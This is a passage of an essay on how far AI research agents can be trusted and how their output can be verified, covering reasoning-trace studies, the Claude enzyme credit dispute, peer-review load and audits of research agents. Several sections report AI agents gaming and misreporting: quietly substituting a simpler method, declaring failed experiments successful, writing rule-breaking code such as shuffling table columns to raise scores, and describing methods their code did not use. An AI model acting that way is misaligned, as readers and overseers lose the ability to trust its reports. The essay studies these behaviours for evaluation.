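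If CDO1 also predicted the response of cell lines that nobody had measured at the time, it wouldn't matter how Kosmos had found the gene, because Kosmos couldn't have searched through those data. Nusrat and Nusrat say that independent data would have been better, and that their tests can confirm an association but not a cause. Kosmos had described both genes as regulators of the response, which is a causal claim.

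### When the reasoning looks bad

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, take the opposite approach and judge AI systems by how they reason. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. In one task, the agent must identify the metals dissolved in an unknown solution by adding reagents and watching for colour changes or solids forming. Other tasks are closer to following a recipe, such as setting up a standard simulation of a material.

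For a sample of these runs, a language model labelled each step in the reasoning trace as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a change of belief and so on. In 68% of the traces, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. The agent revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26% of the traces.

The 26% is a share of all the traces, including any in which the agent met no contrary evidence. An agent whose first idea was right may have had nothing to revise, and its trace would count among the other 74%.

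Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the knowledge such agents produce "cannot be justified by the process that generated it". Taken literally, this means the knowledge could still be justified in other ways, such as by a chemist testing the solution herself. The conclusion matters most for someone who has only the agent's report, like the teacher who read one on creatine.

Even for her, bad reasoning is weaker evidence of an unreliable result than it seems. Agents ignored evidence most often on the recipe-like tasks, in 82% of traces, yet the best agents came close to perfect scores on these tasks when given enough guidance. On tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, agents ignored evidence in 60% of traces, but even the best agent scored below 60% at the hardest level of two of these tasks. Following a recipe probably gives an agent less reason to react to each result. So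 a reader can't judge how far to trust an answer from the amount of ignored evidence alone.

Repeating the tasks gives better evidence of unreliability. On two of the hypothesis-driven tasks, the chance that an agent would succeed every time in four to six attempts was below 5%. A reliabilist could have found this from the results alone, without reading the traces. The traces are more useful for guessing how an agent will do on a new kind of problem, where it has no track record. An agent that never tests its hypotheses has no way of noticing when a familiar approach has stopped working.

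The measurements have limits too. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all of which are now well behind the best models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the traces, and people agreed with about 96% of its labels in a check of only 25 traces. Traces often leave out what influenced a model, so an agent may take account of a result without writing that down.

Newer models can reach similar results by what look like very different routes. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace*, Bansal and Balaji (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 124 scientific tasks each. Another language model judged that they had succeeded on 84 to 89% of them, but Claude made about 2.5 errors per task and GPT-5.4 made 0.08. Most of Claude's errors were failed attempts to use a tool, such as giving a chemistry database the name of a gene, and it evidently recovered from most of them. Bansal and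 Balaji also used an odd method to sort the errors by type. They identified reasoning errors by searching for phrases such as "let me correct", so a model that caught its own mistake was counted as having made one, while a model that missed the same mistake might not be. Ríos-García's team would have counted such a correction in the model's favour if contrary evidence had prompted it.

But some faults in the process do make the result wrong. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had AI agents attempt four machine-learning studies from idea to finished paper, and three failed. In one, the plan was to combine a particular model with planning by tree search. Training was slow, and after 1% of the steps had run, the agent rewrote the program to use a simpler, more common method. A paper that described the original plan would have reported results for an untested method.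 Agents also declared success when an experiment had plainly failed. Someone without access to the agent's reasoning can still catch the switch by reading the code and the false success by rerunning the experiment, but a reader who sees only the paper could miss both.

### Experiments that come with a score

The best current models may be much better at research than those in the April study. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. Each of the eight tasks was a problem in AI research, such as selecting data for training a language model. The model described an experiment in words, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the results, and the model then decided what to try next. The model could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip.

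Twenty-four experts, at least two per task, worked under the same conditions and without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The benchmark compares a model with the best human attempt on each task:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{chip hours the expert needed to reach a score}}{\text{chip hours the model needed to reach it}}.$$

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it typically needed less than half the expert's computing time to reach a good solution. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final solutions has improved more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of speeding up.

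Jaffe and Sherburn did not analyse how the models reasoned, so Opus 5.5 might still leave hypotheses in its traces untested. But a model that ignored most of its results would be unlikely to choose experiments more efficiently than the best of several experts. At the very least, the figures from the April study shouldn't be applied to current models without a new test.

*TasteVal*'s designers also deliberately chose problems that are unusually easy to verify and give quick feedback. When a model submitted a solution, it received a score on one set of data, but its final mark came from another set that it never saw. If the model had a wrong idea, its score would soon stop rising. Kosmos got no such signal when it concluded that ageing neurons were being eaten. *TasteVal* can show at most that models do research well when their mistakes are exposed quickly, and in much of biology that takes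 months or never happens.

A few biological questions can be tested quickly. If an AI system designs a protein to stick to a certain target, a laboratory can make the protein and measure whether it sticks. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, the researchers included two targets from recent competitions so that Claude couldn't rely on recorded successes in its training data or online. They also required Claude to check that its designs were original, which a binding test couldn't have shown because a copied protein would stick too.

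### Who found the repeats?

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), they collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, picked out 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote reports on 20 of these for people to read. One system had a reverse transcriptase next to a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The layout resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

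*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's paper by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a physical finding that is fairly easy to check, because anyone with the DNA sequence can see the repeats. The paper also reports laboratory tests in which the row of repeats produced separate short pieces of RNA during infection by one virus, so the repeats probably do something. Nobody knows what, and there is no evidence that the system can edit genes.

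The dispute is about where the finding came from. In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) reported for CNN the objection of Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen. Comparing his earlier research with Anthropic's, he said, "It is essentially the same finding." Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) dates the earlier research to 2022. Mestre had kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. He said in a New York Times story, republished by The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he couldn't prove it. He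 thinks it more likely that people and existing knowledge played a larger part in guiding the search than the company's account suggests.

Anthropic wrote in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that the agents worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Recul's summary of the company's account, its staff only wrote the initial prompt and did the later laboratory work. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

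Anthropic has some evidence for its account. Yoon and colleagues say that transcripts of the search show Claude looking directly at the DNA and recognising the repeats as unusual. One agent called the sequence "spectacular". The researchers also connect this behaviour to activity inside the model that responds to repeated DNA, which is harder to dismiss than the model's own words. So Claude quite likely did spot the pattern during the search.

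People may still have contributed a good deal. Anthropic's scientists chose to search among reverse transcriptases, and they knew that in bacteria these enzymes often occur beside partner genes and RNA that doesn't code for protein. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, whom Recul quotes, noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gave the agents more credit, saying they had started from a broad direction and used their own judgement about what mattered. Both may be right, since the scientists could have chosen a promising place to look and Claude could then have noticed what was there.

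Further laboratory work may show that the repeats guide an enzyme to its target, but it won't settle whether Claude, Mestre or both noticed them first. To judge that, outsiders would need Mestre's dated drafts, which were unpublished when he raised his objection, the full instructions that Anthropic gave the agents, and a record of Claude's training data. Only Anthropic has that record, and it is a party to the dispute.

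The origin of a finding affects how strong the evidence for it is, as well as how much credit Mestre should get. If he and Claude reached the same result independently, their agreement is evidence that the pattern is there and worth attention. That evidence is weaker if his work somehow reached the model, or if both followed the same hints in earlier papers.

A correct result is poor evidence that an AI system can make discoveries if the system may have learned the result in training. Rodriques and Hinks raise this concern about one of the three human findings that Kosmos reproduced, a set of mathematical rules for how neurons connect. Kosmos did not open the paper that had reported those rules, but the paper was published before the training cutoff of Kosmos's language models, so the models may have learned the rules from it.

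## Does checking keep up with faster production?

Kosmos can turn a dataset into several reports in 12 hours, but the scientists who judged 102 of its statements had to redo an analysis or search the literature for each one. In *AI for Auto-Research*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI systems for every stage of research and concluded that these systems often produce plausible results faster than they can verify them. One system in the survey wrote papers for about $15 each, and another wrote 100 papers in 228 hours.

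Checking could catch up if it became faster too. But a researcher who saves time by using an agent may also become less able to criticise its output.

### What the slow steps teach

Suppose the pharmacologist spends a week reviewing the creatine trials by hand. She happens to notice that the third and sixth papers have the same hospital, the same months and the same number of patients, and she begins to suspect that both describe one trial. She also finds that most of the trials were short and that they measured memory in different ways. By the end she has an average and knows several ways it could be wrong.

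An agent can give her the average in twenty minutes. She can verify it by rerunning the script, but that won't reveal that two papers share patients. She would have to think of that herself, without having done the week of reading that would have suggested it.

Peer reviewers often criticise research they did not do, and they may notice faults that the authors have grown used to. But reviewers have usually done similar work before, which is how they know where such studies go wrong. An experienced pharmacologist probably loses little by having an agent do one review, but a student who has an agent do every review may never learn what to look for.

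### Three illusions of understanding

*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) argues that AI tools can make scientists believe they understand more than they do. It describes four roles scientists imagine for AI. An Oracle reads the literature and suggests hypotheses, a Surrogate generates data (for example, by simulating survey respondents), a Quant analyses datasets too large for people, and an Arbiter judges papers. The teacher's agent is mostly an Oracle.

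Nobody can know everything, so people rely on others and sometimes mistake others' understanding for their own. In one experiment that Messeri and Crockett cite, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon said, without any basis, that they understood it better themselves. In another, students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated what they knew.

A scientist whose model predicts something with 97% accuracy may think she can explain it, even if the model has little to do with what produces the data. Messeri and Crockett call this an illusion of explanatory depth.

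Scientists under the illusion of exploratory breadth think they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI tools can test. Convenient methods have narrowed research before. When online studies became popular in social science, researchers turned to self-report questionnaires and measured actual behaviour less often.

An AI tool reflects the views in its training data and those of its developers. The illusion of objectivity is the belief that the tool has no point of view, or that it can represent everyone's. A psychologist with this belief might survey simulated people and think she has sampled the public.

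The last two illusions accompany what Messeri and Crockett call scientific monocultures, in which one method or point of view crowds out the others. A monoculture is efficient, but the same error can affect all of it. Messeri and Crockett fear a phase of science in which "we produce more but understand less".

They don't expect better models to solve this, since scientists may trust better models even more. They accept that some uses carry little risk, such as writing emails or producing code the user could have written herself. By that standard, a creatine report is fairly safe for the pharmacologist but not for the teacher.

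Most of their evidence about illusions comes from experiments on the general public and students, not on scientists using AI. The participants in the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues weren't scientists either, but the result fits the first illusion well, since they said that arguments written without access to the AI's reasoning had helped them understand it.

### Replies to Messeri and Crockett

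One possible reply is that scientists already depend on work they can't check, as Hardwig pointed out. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, answer much as Koskinen did that when scientists rely on a human expert, somebody still understands the work. But they accept that understanding is a matter of degree, since few researchers calculate by hand what their statistical software calculates.

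Heidari and Mohseni also divide understanding into three parts: comprehending a result, being able to challenge it, and keeping the skills to work without a particular AI system. They think people can often still comprehend AI results, and that heavy reliance on AI mainly erodes the other two. This fits the case of the pharmacologist, who comprehends the average but may not know enough about the trials to challenge it. However, they argue from an account of what science is for and don't measure how much skill people lose.

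*Against the Pathologization of Scientific Understanding* replies to a different article about illusions in science, but one of its objections applies here too. It argues that the article mistakes the limits of individuals for failures of the whole scientific system. Colleagues may correct a scientist who overrates her own understanding. This objection answers the illusion of explanatory depth well, but it is weaker against the other two illusions because colleagues who use the same tool may miss the same things.

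AI tools also don't have to produce monocultures. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, tested the idea in a simulation. Each research team's strategy is a list of $N$ yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to use a certain animal model. The value of the strategy is

$$f(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the contribution of decision $i$, which also depends on $K$ of the other decisions. If $K$ is large, a change that looks like an improvement can lead a team away from the best strategy. Teams can experiment within their own expertise, copy a more successful neighbour, or ask an AI that advises on some of the decisions.

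In the simulation, giving every team the same AI advice helped only when the decisions it covered were fairly separate from the rest and teams used it in moderation. Otherwise, teams settled too early on similar strategies and did worse in the long run. Advice suited to each team's situation helped under a much wider range of conditions, but to give it, an AI needs to know a lot about the team, including things that researchers rarely write down. The simulation shows that the harm depends on how people design and use the tools, but not which conditions hold in real laboratories.

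### The cost of checking a report

Suppose a report makes 60 claims, and each takes three minutes to check. Checking them all takes three hours. If a fifth are wrong, close to the failure rate scientists found for Kosmos, the report has 12 wrong claims.

Most readers would check a sample. If the teacher picks ten claims at random, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is

$$1 - \frac{48}{60}\times\frac{47}{59}\times\cdots\times\frac{39}{51} \approx 0.91.$$

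So half an hour is usually enough to find out that the report contains errors. But on average she will find and correct only two of the 12, leaving ten in the report. If all ten claims in her sample are right, that is only mildly reassuring, because by the usual 5% standard as many as 14 of the 60 could still be wrong.

Whether the agent saves time depends on what she needs from the report. If she needs every claim to be right, and replacing a wrong one takes 15 minutes, the work after the agent finishes takes

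$$60 \times 3 + 12 \times 15 = 360 \text{ minutes},$$

or six hours. That is a good bargain if she would otherwise have spent a week on the research, but a bad one if she could have done it in an afternoon. (Her own work would have contained mistakes too, so the fair comparison is with a version that she had also checked.)

The agent saves far more time if the conclusion depends on only a few claims, since she can check six claims in 18 minutes. It also saves time when errors do little harm, as when she only wants a list of papers to read and a bad suggestion wastes a few minutes of her time.

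Three minutes may be enough to find a sentence in a trial report, but many claims would take longer to check, and redoing a statistical analysis can take hours. Even checking for the full three hours would not reveal a trial that the report left out.

### What 15 researchers delegated

*How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 15 researchers thought aloud while using AI in the early stages of a project. Eleven were doctoral students, most of them well advanced. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, they explored and summarised the literature and came up with research questions. They first used an AI tool of their choice, then Research Rabbit, which finds related papers through citations, and Elicit, which summarises and extracts information from papers.

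Ten of the 15 kept AI to supporting tasks, such as summarising large numbers of papers and keeping track of their decisions. Nine insisted on judging for themselves what was valuable, relevant or correct. Eight checked authors' names, publication years and citations by hand, often more than once. One preferred to read a paper's abstract first because AI tools had taken things out of context before.

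Names and dates are easy to check but don't show that a paper supports a claim. To judge quality, participants often relied on knowing the authors' earlier work, which a newcomer can't do. One participant, an associate professor, worried that students wouldn't know whether the information applied to their question. Many of the doctoral students had started their training before AI tools were common, so they had already learned to do research without them.

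Another participant complained that he couldn't tell how a tool chose which papers to add after a search, so he couldn't know whether a missing paper was a deliberate exclusion or a failure. Checking citations by hand wouldn't have told him.

Gautam and colleagues conclude that using AI often adds mental effort instead of reducing it. That may be true, but the study can't establish it because nobody did the same tasks without AI. Participants also said that the tools helped them find and skim papers faster. The counts are rough too, because the seven researchers who weren't recorded as checking repeatedly by hand may do so in their own work, and explaining themselves aloud may have made the others more careful than usual.

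### More papers from the same people

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how researchers' output changes when they adopt AI. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They used software to detect AI-written text in abstracts and compared authors before and after their first flagged paper with similar authors who had none. AI adoption was associated with increases in output of 36% in a repository covering mainly physics, mathematics and computing, 53% in biology, and 60% in the social sciences and humanities. The increases were largest for researchers with Asian names, many of whom probably write in a second language.

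More complex writing used to be a sign of a better paper, or at least of one more likely to be published. Among the flagged papers, those with more complex writing were less likely to be published. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same pattern. Editors who used good prose as a rough guide to which papers deserved attention have therefore lost that guide at a time when they have more papers to read.

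The reversal may be partly due to the detection method, which tends to miss authors who thoroughly rewrite AI text, so the flagged papers may come disproportionately from careless authors. AI also may not have caused the rise in output, because someone having a productive year writes more papers and so has more chances of being flagged. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish cause.

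The final version of *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), published in Nature in 2026, covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But the topics in a batch of AI papers were 4.63% less spread out than those in a batch of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also engaged with one another 22% less than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues think AI draws researchers towards subjects with plenty of data, much as AlphaFold2 drew experiments towards familiar proteins.

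This comparison of two kinds of papers does not show that science as a whole has become narrower. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and most used older machine-learning methods rather than language models.

Kusumegi and colleagues instead found signs of broadening. Researchers who adopted language models cited more books and slightly newer, less famous papers. Both results can be true, since a researcher might use a chatbot to find unusual references while working on the same data-rich problem as other researchers.

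Hao and colleagues also found that teams on AI papers averaged 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 on other papers. If AI is doing the work that juniors used to do, fewer people will learn from that work how studies go wrong. But AI papers may need fewer people because they involve more computing and less laboratory work.

Neither study measured how many of the additional papers were correct.

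### The load on reviewers

Some of the best evidence on reviewing comes from a study by Gartenberg and colleagues of 6,957 submissions to the journal *Organization Science* between 2021 and 2026, summarised in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026). Submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release, which gave editors and reviewers more work. Much of the increase was in manuscripts that scored high for AI assistance.

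Some of the extra papers in other fields add very little. According to the same survey, Maupin and colleagues examined 3,465 studies of links between exposures and health outcomes in NHANES, a large American health survey, and found 411 effectively redundant. They also showed that someone could produce three differently worded versions of a paper, in about two hours each, without triggering the usual warnings for copied text.

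Machine-learning conferences have grown even faster. ICLR, one of the largest, had 7,243 submissions in 2024 and 19,525 in 2026. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports that 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews for the 2026 conference, or about four each. According to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), submissions for 2027 look set to exceed 60,000. If each paper got as many reviews as before and each reviewer wrote as many, the conference would need

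$$18{,}054 \times \frac{60{,}000}{19{,}525} \approx 55{,}500$$

reviewers. More papers also mean more authors who could review, and ICLR asks each submission to supply a reviewer from among its authors. About a fifth of the 2026 submissions didn't. ICLR now limits authors to 20 submissions each.

We can't attribute all this growth to AI writing tools, because machine learning was expanding rapidly anyway. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* also warns that the totals don't show whether any particular reviewer had more work.

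### When faster checking would be enough

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, describe the balance between claims and checking with a ratio they call verification pressure:

$$\Lambda = \frac{R\,C}{B}.$$

Here $R$ is the number of claims that arrive in a given time, $C$ is the cost of checking one properly, and $B$ is the reviewers' total capacity. If $\Lambda$ is 1 or less, reviewers can check everything. Above 1, they can check only a share $q = 1/\Lambda$ and must judge the rest by appearances. The correlation between a paper's score and its true quality is then

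$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (1-q)^2 r}},$$

where $r$ compares the errors people make when judging by appearances with the real differences in quality between papers.

If reviewers could only just keep up and the number of claims then doubled, $q$ would fall to one half and, with $r = 1$, the correlation would drop from 1 to 0.89. The formula assumes that every score mixes the two kinds of judgement. If reviewers instead checked half the papers properly and only skimmed the others, $(1-q)^2$ would become $(1-q)$, and the correlation would fall further, to 0.82.

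In the model, authors also put more effort into making a paper look good when reviewers check fewer of its claims. The numbers are only illustrations, since real reviewers never checked everything. Optimists can argue that more claims do no harm if AI reduces the effort of checking each claim at the same rate as the number of claims grows.

Checking could keep up, since AI tools can do some of it. If software cut the time per claim in the invented report from three minutes to 30 seconds, checking all 60 claims would take half an hour.

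Optimists can also argue that errors matter less if people correct them quickly. OpenAI, for example, withdrew three of its 722 mathematical manuscripts the day after releasing them. The number of uncorrected errors in a field at any time is roughly

$$\text{new errors per year} \times \text{average years until correction}.$$

A field that publishes 100 wrong results a year and takes three years to correct each one has about 300 in circulation. If it publishes three times as many papers with the same error rate, it has to correct each error within a year to stay at 300. Errors that nobody notices accumulate no matter how quickly the field corrects the others.

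Mistakes are easiest to notice when a test soon exposes them, as in the machine-learning tasks of *TasteVal*. In most research, noticing them depends on a person who knows enough to be suspicious. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* argues that at the research frontier, even in mathematics, somebody very skilled has to check the answer. A late correction may also not help the teacher if she has already acted on the report.

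### Data that would settle the question

Better records from journals and conferences would show whether checking is keeping up. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* calls for data on which papers reviewers receive, how long they spend on them and what they verify. Researchers could also audit randomly chosen papers, some written with AI and some without, and record the error rate, the hours each check took and how long errors went uncorrected.

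None of this would show whether people lose the ability to criticise research when an agent does the slow work, but an experiment could. Researchers would randomly assign people to review a set of trials by hand or with an agent, and record the total time, including checking. Both groups would then receive a new report with planted faults, such as patients counted twice and an important trial left out. If the agent group found as many faults as the other group, it would mean that the slow steps teach less than critics of AI research suppose. The experiment should test students and experienced researchers separately, because the loss is likely to be greatest for people who have never done the work by hand.

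## What verification would require

Software that checks a claim in 30 seconds is useful only if it checks the claim the report makes. In November 2026, Eigner and colleagues set out a procedure meant to ensure that it does. They intended it for large batches of AI results, but most of the steps would also work on a single report about creatine.

### Fixing the claim before checking it

1. A person approves a list of the claims, word for word, and decides what would count as confirming each one. Nobody may change the list after that, so the AI can't replace a hard claim with an easier one.
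2. Several tools check each claim. The AI writes the code for each tool from the approved wording and never from another tool's code, because one misreading could then spread to all of them.
3. The AI translates each piece of code back into a plain sentence. For creatine it might be "this script averages memory scores from eight trials of people aged 19 to 81". Someone who can't read code can compare that with the claim.
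4. An auditor, which may be another AI, compares the code with the claims. It also changes one thing at a time and runs the check again.
5. Each claim gets one of five verdicts.

The tools should be trusted for different reasons. For instance, a proof assistant's result depends on axioms and logic, while a numerical program's depends on rounding errors staying small.

The tests in step 4 can expose code that ignores part of a claim. Suppose the creatine script should include only people over sixty. The auditor raises the limit to ninety, which should leave almost no data. If the average stays the same, the script never used the age limit.

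The auditor doesn't see the reasoning of the AI that wrote the code, because a persuasive explanation of a faulty script could lead the auditor into the same mistake.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example from the creatine report |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The audit found no difference between claim and check | The script averages the trials the report describes |
| Proof changed | The claim holds, but for a different reason from the one given | The average is right, but the script weighted the trials differently from the report's description |
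| Not proven | A faithful attempt failed | Nobody can get the average from the published trials |
| Undecided | Nobody can establish whether claim and check match | "Improves memory" could mean two different tests |
| Statement changed | The check answers a different question | The average includes students |

If several verdicts apply, the one lowest in the table counts. A changed statement is the worst because readers would mistake the result for an answer to the original question.

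The person responsible for the claims makes decisions at four points, none of which requires her to write code. Before the run, she states the claims and how to interpret any ambiguous wording she cares about. After the tools finish, she reviews the interpretations the AI used. After the audit, she decides for each mismatch whether to try again, accept it with a label, openly change the claim, or stop and list the gaps. At the end, she accepts or rejects the verdicts and confirms the record of which decisions were hers and which were the AI's.

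### Two claims and three tools

Eigner and colleagues ran the first part of this procedure on the claim that 6 divides $n^3 - n$ for every natural number $n$, and on the earlier claim that the largest value of $xe^{-x}$ for $x \ge 0$ is 0.37. A fixed rule split the second claim into an exact and a rounded reading, and the tools checked both.

The three tools, Wolfram Language, MATLAB and Lean, took about a minute and a half in total. Lean's proof about the maximum starts from the fact that $t + 1 \le e^t$ for every $t$. Setting $t = x - 1$ gives $x \le e^{x-1}$, and multiplying both sides by $e^{-x}$ gives

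$$xe^{-x} \le e^{-1} \approx 0.3679.$$

The function's maximum is exactly $1/e$, reached at $x = 1$. Wolfram Language and Lean both refuted the claim when its number was read as exact and proved it when the number was read as rounded. MATLAB found the point $x = 1$ but couldn't show that the function is no higher elsewhere, so its result was inconclusive.

All three tools confirmed the claim about 6, but the translation into plain words exposed a gap in MATLAB's version. The code wrote $n$ as $6k + r$ and tested each remainder $r$ from 0 to 5. These cases cover every natural number, but this fact appeared only in a code comment, which MATLAB doesn't check. The gap was harmless here, but a similar one in a long argument might not be.

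Eigner and colleagues didn't run the audit on this example, so it doesn't show how well the procedure works. They also haven't measured how many mistakes the procedure catches or how much human time it takes. They haven't evaluated their statistics tool either, though it would suit the creatine report better. With that tool, the AI writes all the code before seeing any result, so it can't adjust an analysis that comes out badly. But nobody would know what the AI had tried before it settled on the plan.

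### Tracing each claim to its evidence

A developer can also make an agent record its evidence as it works. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra et al., 2026) describes a Google system that takes its references from a scholarly database and reads up to 100 papers in full. As it drafts a paper, it tags each factual claim with a source, such as a line in the experiment log. It then checks each claim against its source and rewrites or removes any that don't match. Of 639 claims containing numbers, 627 matched the log. But the system strips the tags from the finished paper, so a reader would need the underlying files to trace a claim to its source.

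The researchers also audited 75 papers, 15 each from ScientistOne and four other research agents. All the papers were about computing problems with automatic scoring. The audit reran each program to see if it got the reported score, looked for code that broke the rules of the task, searched for every reference in scholarly databases, and compared the described method with the code. (Scores on one of the five problems vary with the hardware, so the first check covers only 12 papers per system.)

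| System | Scores reproduced | Papers with rule-breaking code | Invented references | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

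AI Scientist-v2 was a poor fit for these tasks, and Meng and colleagues advise against comparing its rule-breaking and method figures with the others.

DeepScientist's scores were nearly always right, but two-thirds of its papers described a method that didn't match the code. Someone who checked only the scores would have trusted those papers and might have tried to build on a method nobody had tested. Even ScientistOne wrote one paper that described a language model guiding a search, when the code was a simple routing rule that used no language model. Its own claim checker didn't catch the mismatch.

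Google designed both the system and the audit, so the system's good result isn't surprising. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) calls the system an experimental prototype. It also says that the evidence attached to a claim must support that claim, but for references the audit tests only whether the cited paper exists. People confirmed the faults that the first three checks found but didn't search systematically for faults the checks had missed. A creatine report also has no automatic score to reproduce.

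### What is left for people

In the system built by Medvedev and colleagues, Lean checks the reasoning and a researcher approves the assumptions. This leaves people much less to read, but what remains is hard to read because the assumptions and conclusions are written in Lean. In seven of the eight runs, the researcher had to review the work more than once, even though the problems were well defined. Medvedev and colleagues accept that scientists would need to become fluent in Lean or a similar language.

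A pharmacologist could rely on plain-language translations instead, as in Eigner and colleagues' procedure, though a translation can be wrong too. Medvedev and colleagues also suggest building databases of expert-certified assumptions. Such a database might work for the heat capacity of water, but probably not for whether the people in eight creatine trials were enough like the teacher.

None of these methods tests whether a finding holds up in new data. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage et al., 2026) used 39 published claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already tried to replicate, about half of them successfully. An AI agent had to look for new data, write down its plan in advance, run the analysis and decide whether the claim held up. The best model, GPT-5, agreed with the human teams on 30 of the 39 claims (77%), compared with about half for guessing.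 With so few claims, the true rate could be from about 62 to 87%.

GPT-5 was good at running code but poor at finding data. Suitable data were available online for 19 of the claims. GPT-5 found at least one of the right sources for 12 of them and all of the right sources for only three. The researchers then supplied the correct data for the later stages, so the 77% overstates what the agent could have done alone. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are probably better. But 19 of the 39 studies were experiments, such as a creatine trial, and even a better model would need new participants to replicate them.

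The Center for Open Science (COS), which led the project, is now building a test of whether results hold when agents analyse the same data in different but equally justifiable ways. This matters for the creatine report too, because a pharmacologist could reasonably have chosen another memory test or another way of weighting the trials.

### When a second check counts

It is tempting to have one AI model check another's work. Suppose a fifth of the claims in a report are wrong, and a checker accepts all the right claims and a quarter of the wrong ones. A claim that passes then has a

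$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.25}{0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.25} \approx 5.9\%$$

chance of being wrong. How much a second check adds depends on $m$, the share of the remaining wrong claims that it also accepts. If a claim passes both checks, the chance that it is wrong is

$$\frac{0.05\,m}{0.80 + 0.05\,m}.$$

If the two checkers' mistakes are unrelated, $m$ is 0.25 and the chance that the claim is wrong falls to 1.5%. If the second checker misses everything the first one missed, $m$ is 1 and the chance is still 5.9%, so the second approval gives the user no more reason to believe the claim.

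AI models seem to share blind spots. Kelly and colleagues found that different models tended to fail on the same easy prompts. In the ScientistOne audit, for example, three of the five research agents, including ScientistOne, independently found the same way to raise their score on one task, which was to shuffle values between a table's columns. All five agents ran on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may be why. The audit then used five AI votes to judge whether each paper's code broke the rules. A majority flagged the trick in AI-Researcher's paper, but only two of the five votes flagged it in DeepScientist's and one in ScientistOne's, so the table above counts those two papers as clean.

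Majority voting is a poor way to find faults that are hard to see. If each of five independent votes has a 30% chance of catching a fault, a majority will catch it only 16% of the time, but at least one will catch it 83% of the time. So a person should look at the code whenever even one vote flags a fault. This means more false alarms: if each vote wrongly flags 5% of sound papers, a person will have to look at about 23% of them.

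Using different software doesn't guarantee independence either. Eigner and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently developed programs still failed in related ways. In Eigner and colleagues' example, the same AI wrote the code for all three tools and translated it back into words, so it could have made the same misreading three times. They recommend repeating part of the audit with a different model or a person.

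A second check is most useful if it differs from the first at the step where the suspected error could have occurred. Rerunning the creatine average in another statistics package can reveal a software bug, but not a number that the agent copied wrongly from a trial. A pharmacologist who takes the numbers from the papers herself can find the copying error, but not a missing trial. A systematic review based on a separate search can reveal the missing trial.

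Users can also test a checker directly. The pharmacologist could change one number in the report, remove one trial, and see whether the checker detects both changes.

### What developers would have to disclose

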